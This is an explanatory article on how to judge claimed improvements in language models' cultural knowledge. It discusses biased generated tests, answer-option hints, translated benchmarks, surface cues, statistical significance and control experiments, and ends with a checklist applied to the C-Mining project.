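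Each model's texts in Bemba and Aymara resembled one another even on different topics, and all three models used a less varied vocabulary than people did. The bias was strongest in languages with little training text, which are often the languages of cultures that most need new training data. Generated tests still worked well for comparing models that were far apart in quality.

Neither study was about culture, and neither tested a student on questions written by its teacher. A student trained on thousands of the teacher's answers would probably also have an advantage on such questions, though a smaller one than the teacher. The CulFiT project's Llama student gained 8.4 points on the team's own test, which resembled the training data, and 3.4 points on BLEnD. The two tests differ in difficulty and scoring, so the gap is only weak evidence of bias. A developer can avoid this possible bias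 by using a test that the teacher did not help write or grade.

### Hints in the answer options

Multiple-choice tests are easy to mark, but the options can help a model answer correctly when it lacks the knowledge being tested. *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?*, a 2026 study by Blessing Ngozi Uzor and others about the Igbo people of southern Nigeria, provides evidence of this. The team prepared 296 questions from Igbo sources and asked each in two forms. The model had to choose among four options in one form and explain the answer in two to four sentences in the other.

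When the questions were in English, Llama 3.3 70B chose the right option 99.0% of the time, and a model trained on African languages did so 99.5% of the time. The models also gave free-form answers to 59 of the questions in English, in Igbo and in a mixture of the two, and an Igbo linguist marked them. On these questions, Gemini 2.0 Flash chose the right option 97.2% of the time but gave a fully correct explanation 26.0% of the time. For GPT-4o mini, the figures were 87.0% and 2.3%. None of the other six models got more than 4.5% of its explanations fully right.

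These models are from 2024 and 2025, and the strongest models of late 2026 would probably do much better. The two forms also test different things, since someone can know what a family does at a funeral without being able to explain why. Only one person marked the answers, and the marks for accuracy and for richness of detail were identical in every case. The researchers argue that an inaccurate answer can't be rich, but the rater may not have judged the two separately. Even so, a difference of 70 points or more is too large to be explained by strict marking alone.

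The options in a question can help someone answer it without knowing the culture. One of the printed questions is about a proverb that tells people to share resources with the extended family first and the nuclear family second. A wrong option says that they must divide everything into equal individual portions "to promote absolute egalitarianism". The researchers wrote this option to catch models that fall back on Western ideas, but a reader who has never heard of the Igbo could rule it out because it doesn't sound like a proverb.

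*Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) measured the effect of the wrong options by changing them and keeping the facts the same. With randomly chosen wrong options, one of its models answered 42.4% of questions correctly in Persian and 67.4% in English. With harder options, the scores fell to 32.4% and 51.6%. Geography was one of the hints in the random options. A model asked where a Persian poet was born can pick Shiraz over Lyon, Osaka and Lima without having learned anything about the poet.

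Even the order of the options can affect scores. When the Igbo team shuffled them, scores fell significantly for four of the eight models, including Gemini 2.0 Flash. A student model trained on generated multiple-choice questions may learn such patterns very well, particularly if the teacher model tends to put the right answer in the same place.

A team can check how much a score depends on the answer options by removing them. When Putri and colleagues did this, GPT-4 Turbo's score on Indonesian questions fell from 90% to 75%. If marking free answers costs too much, the team can instead show the student model only the options. Guessing among four options gives about 25%, so a student that scores 45% without seeing the questions is getting a lot of help from the options. If that score rose during training, the student also got better at using them.

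### Translated tests and better language skills

Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026), in *Gold vs. Translation*, examined when a translated test can replace a local one. They ran 29 models on machine-translated versions of MMLU and on tests written in Swedish, Danish, Norwegian, Estonian and Lithuanian. They compared the model rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings are the same and about 0 if they are unrelated.

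| Local test | What it covers | Tau |
|---|---|---|
| Skolprov | Swedish university entrance and professional exams | 0.89 |
| NRK-Quiz | Norwegian culture, geography and current affairs | 0.85 |
| DanishCitizenTest | Danish citizenship and residence exams | 0.82 |
| SwedishFacts | People and events in Sweden | 0.51 |

The 29 models form 406 pairs. Ignoring ties, a tau of 0.89 means the two tests rank about 22 of those pairs in opposite order, while a tau of 0.51 means they do so for about 100.

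Strong models do well on most tests, so similar rankings aren't enough to show that a translated test measures local knowledge. The researchers predicted each model's local score from its size and its reading skills in the language, then added its score on translated MMLU as a predictor. This explained a further 12.8% of the variation between models on Skolprov, but added nothing significant for SwedishFacts.

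This fits the idea that translated exams miss local facts, but SwedishFacts was also the only test with free answers, so the low agreement may come from the answer format as well as the subject. Translated MMLU predicted scores on the Norwegian quiz well, even though the quiz covers local content. The study also compared different models, not the same model before and after training. Since translated exams keep their foreign subject matter, a developer who claims a gain in local knowledge needs a local test.

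Tests of local knowledge also need checking. People from each region helped write BLEnD, but the Igbo team points out that it asks for the main Thanksgiving dish in Northern Nigeria, where people don't celebrate Thanksgiving. This can happen when every region gets the same question with only the region's name changed.

A local test in the local language raises another problem, because a student may do better on it just by reading the language better. Zhang, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *The Masked Advantage*, tried to separate the two. They gave about 80 models two kinds of multiple-choice questions, some about a particular culture and some unrelated to any culture. The models answered both kinds in English and in one of 13 other languages. The researchers modelled the probability of a correct answer as

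P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

where b is the difficulty of the question and θ is the model's ability with that kind of question in that language. A question has the same b in both languages, so difficulty cancels out when one θ is subtracted from the other. They then calculated

knowledge gap = (θ_local − θ_English, cultural questions) − (θ_local − θ_English, other questions)

PersianMind, a model adapted to Persian, did 0.14 better in Persian than in English on the cultural questions but 0.55 worse on the others, so its knowledge gap was 0.69. The gap was positive in 98% of the reported combinations of model and language. This suggests that models often have local knowledge that they can't use because their language skills are poor. Similarly, in the Igbo results, Gemini 2.0 Flash's marks for accuracy rose from 0.24 to 0.78 out of 2 when the questions were in Igbo instead of English.

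The researchers compared five of the models, each adapted to a single language, with the average for general models in that language. All five had a smaller disadvantage in the local language on questions unrelated to culture. Two Greek models and a Polish one also had a larger knowledge gap (by 0.32 to 0.44). For PersianMind and an Arabic model, the gap was 0.16 smaller. The researchers conclude that training had mainly improved these two models' language skills.

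That is plausible, but the knowledge gap measures how much easier it is for a model to use local knowledge in the local language than in English, not how much local knowledge it has. If PersianMind had learned a thousand new customs and could describe them equally well in both languages, the gap wouldn't change. The comparison with other models also doesn't show what knowledge each adapted model had before its training.

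The Philippine team could apply the same idea more simply by testing the student on two sets of Tagalog questions, one local and one on general subjects such as physics or world history, both before and after training. If both scores rise by the same amount, better Tagalog is a likely explanation. A clearly larger rise on the local questions would be better evidence of local knowledge, as long as the student's scores on the two sets were similar before training.

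### Names, dishes and what local people think

Free answers avoid the hints in answer options, but superficial details can make them look local. A story with a hero called Ayu who eats rendang seems Indonesian even if nobody in it behaves like an Indonesian. In *Beyond Surface Cues*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested how much of the cultural difference between stories lies in such details. They had 12 models write stories and news reports in English, French and Chinese about people in 18 occupations. From these texts they extracted 4,562 cultural items, such as apple pie, croissants and the Moon Festival, and trained a simple classifier to tell which language each item came from.

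| Version of the item | Language identified correctly (%) |
|---|---|
| Original wording | 99.1 |
| Translated into English | 72.1 |
| Translated, with names removed | 55.8 |
| Guessing | 33.3 |

The classifier therefore relied mostly on wording and names. Its final score is still well above chance, so some difference in content remained. The test is also a little harsh, since the name of a festival is itself part of a culture. Only 6.6% of the stories and reports contained any of these items, so the result is little evidence about the rest.

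A developer can also remove the names from a student's answers, translate the text, and have someone who knows the culture judge whether the advice or behaviour still makes sense there. If training has only taught the student to use more local names, this judge will see little improvement.

Native speakers' ratings can also show when a multiple-choice score is misleading. *Assessing Socio-Cultural Alignment and Technical Safety of Sovereign LLMs* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compares models made for particular countries with general ones, using multiple-choice questions from sources such as citizenship exams. Native speakers also rated longer answers from 1 to 5 without knowing which model had written them. The table shows Norwegian scores for GPT-4o and some of the small models.

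| Model | Multiple choice (%) | Fit with Norwegian culture (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.1 | 5.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 62.4 | 2.9 |
| Nordic-Llama3 8B | 61.4 | 1.8 |
| Qwen2 7B | 57.4 | 2.8 |
| Ministral 8B | 53.5 | 3.3 |
| Exaone 3 7.8B | 45.5 | 3.1 |

Nordic-Llama3 is a version of Llama 3 that a Swedish institute trained on Nordic languages. It scored about the same as the original on the multiple-choice questions, but its longer answers were much worse. Exaone, a Korean model, had the lowest multiple-choice score of the six models but one of the better ratings for longer answers among the small ones. GPT-4o came first on both measures, so the multiple-choice test identified the strongest model but didn't help in choosing among the small ones.

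Typhoon, a Thai version of Llama 3, scored 3.0 for fluency in Thai, compared with 1.0 for the original. For fit with Thai culture, Typhoon scored 3.0, the original 3.5 and GPT-4o 4.0. Training apparently made the model's Thai much better without making its answers fit Thai culture any better. However, the study had only 15 raters for six languages, so a half-point difference may reflect one person's taste. These models also learned from large amounts of ordinary text, so their results can't show what generated questions alone would do.

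### Gains that could be chance

A benchmark is a sample of all the questions its makers could have asked, and a different sample would give a slightly different score. If two models score p₁ and p₂ on n questions, the standard error of the difference between them is

SE = √[(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / n]

Chance alone rarely produces a difference of more than two standard errors. The Philippine team's rise from 45% to 53% on 500 questions would be about two and a half standard errors.

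In the *C-Mining* project, the smaller Qwen model's score on CulturalBench-Hard rose from 34.75% to 40.78%. The full benchmark has 1,696 questions, but some teams have used only about 1,200 of them. With 1,228 questions, the standard error is 1.95 points, so the gain of 6.03 points is about three standard errors. With all 1,696, it would be about three and a half, so chance is an unlikely explanation in either case.

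By the same calculation, scores of 40.13% and 40.78% are too close to show which model is better, because they differ by a third of a standard error. Papers on cultural training often rank methods by gaps of this size, and putting the best score in bold makes the gaps look more important than they are.

The formula treats the two scores as if they came from separate sets of questions, although both models normally answer the same ones. Both will get most of the easy questions right and most of the hard ones wrong, so only the questions on which they differ can show which model is better. Suppose one model alone is right on b questions and the other alone is right on c. McNemar's test, which the Igbo team used for its multiple-choice scores, calculates

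(b − c)² / (b + c)

McNemar's test compares two models using the questions that only one of them answered correctly. If the models are equally good, the test gives a result above 3.84 only about one time in 20. On 1,228 questions, a gap of 0.65 percentage points is eight questions. If one model alone is right on 108 questions and the other alone on 100, the result is 0.3, which is little evidence of a real difference. If the numbers are 10 and 2, the result is 5.3, which is fairly good evidence. The models' total scores can be the same in both cases, so others can run this test only if researchers publish each model's answer to every question, which takes little extra work.

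A paired test on one trained model doesn't show how much scores vary between training runs. *Mind the Gap* trained each model five times with different random seeds. On the questions about China, scores for the method that matched the test's form had a standard deviation of 6.8 points, so a single run could easily have made that method look better or worse than its closest rival. Scores for single countries are also less reliable because they rest on few questions. The German part of that test had 128 statements, which make up only 32 questions of four statements each.

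A high average on a large test can also hide low scores for particular cultures. For *CulturalRiddles*, people from many communities wrote 6,191 riddles in their own languages. The best model solved 79.4% overall, but no model solved more than 22% of the riddles in Lumasaba, from Uganda, or Mongondow, from Indonesia. A student model could gain several points overall while getting worse at a small community's riddles, so a team that claims to have improved a model's knowledge of a particular culture should report the score for that culture.

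### Which gains are good evidence

A developer can answer most of these objections with the right test and a control. If local people wrote the test without the teacher's help, mistakes shared by the teacher and the answer key can't explain the gain. If the student has to write its own answers instead of choosing from options, hints in the options can't explain it either. A gain of several standard errors on such a test is real evidence that the student has become better at answering questions that local people thought worth asking.

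To show that cultural content caused the gain, the developer needs to train a second student on the same number of generated questions from the same teacher, with the same formats and similar lengths, but about subjects unrelated to culture. Both students then get equal practice in reading the language and answering questions, so if the one trained on cultural questions does better, their content is the most likely reason. Without this control, a developer could mistake a general improvement for a cultural one. In *The Art of Asking*, prompts that were only made harder improved scores on cultural questions about as much as culturally adapted prompts did.

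C-Mining's random-seed control comes close to this design. Random Wikipedia entries include some cultural ones, so the comparison probably slightly understates the effect of culture. On CulturalBench-Hard, the larger model scored 3.7 points higher with the selected seeds than with random ones. That is about 1.8 standard errors for 1,228 questions, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. On BLEnD, the difference was 4.7 points. Together, the two results are fairly good evidence that the choice of seeds mattered.

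Gains from other causes can be useful too, but if the developer describes them as cultural knowledge, users may rely on the chatbot for advice about a funeral or a wedding.

### A checklist for a claimed gain

The checklist below uses the result for C-Mining's smaller model, the rise of six points on CulturalBench-Hard.

| What to ask | Answer for C-Mining |
|---|---|
| Did the teacher help to write the test? | No. The test is older than the teacher, though the teacher may have seen it online. |
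| Does the training data share the test's form? | Partly. It includes true-or-false questions. |
| Could the training data overlap with the test? | Copies are unlikely, since the seeds come from Wikipedia and the test from people's own experience. Both may cover the same well-known customs. |
| Does the test require free answers? | No. It asks for true-or-false judgements. |
| Is the gain larger than chance would produce? | Yes. It is about three standard errors. |
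| Did a control student train on as much other generated data? | Only for the larger model. |

The smaller model almost certainly became better at CulturalBench-Hard, but the evidence about the cause comes from the larger model. The larger model scored only 2.4 points higher than its untrained version, a difference that could easily be chance. The team could learn much more by running the random-seed control on the smaller model, because its gain was large enough to estimate how much came from practice and how much from cultural knowledge.
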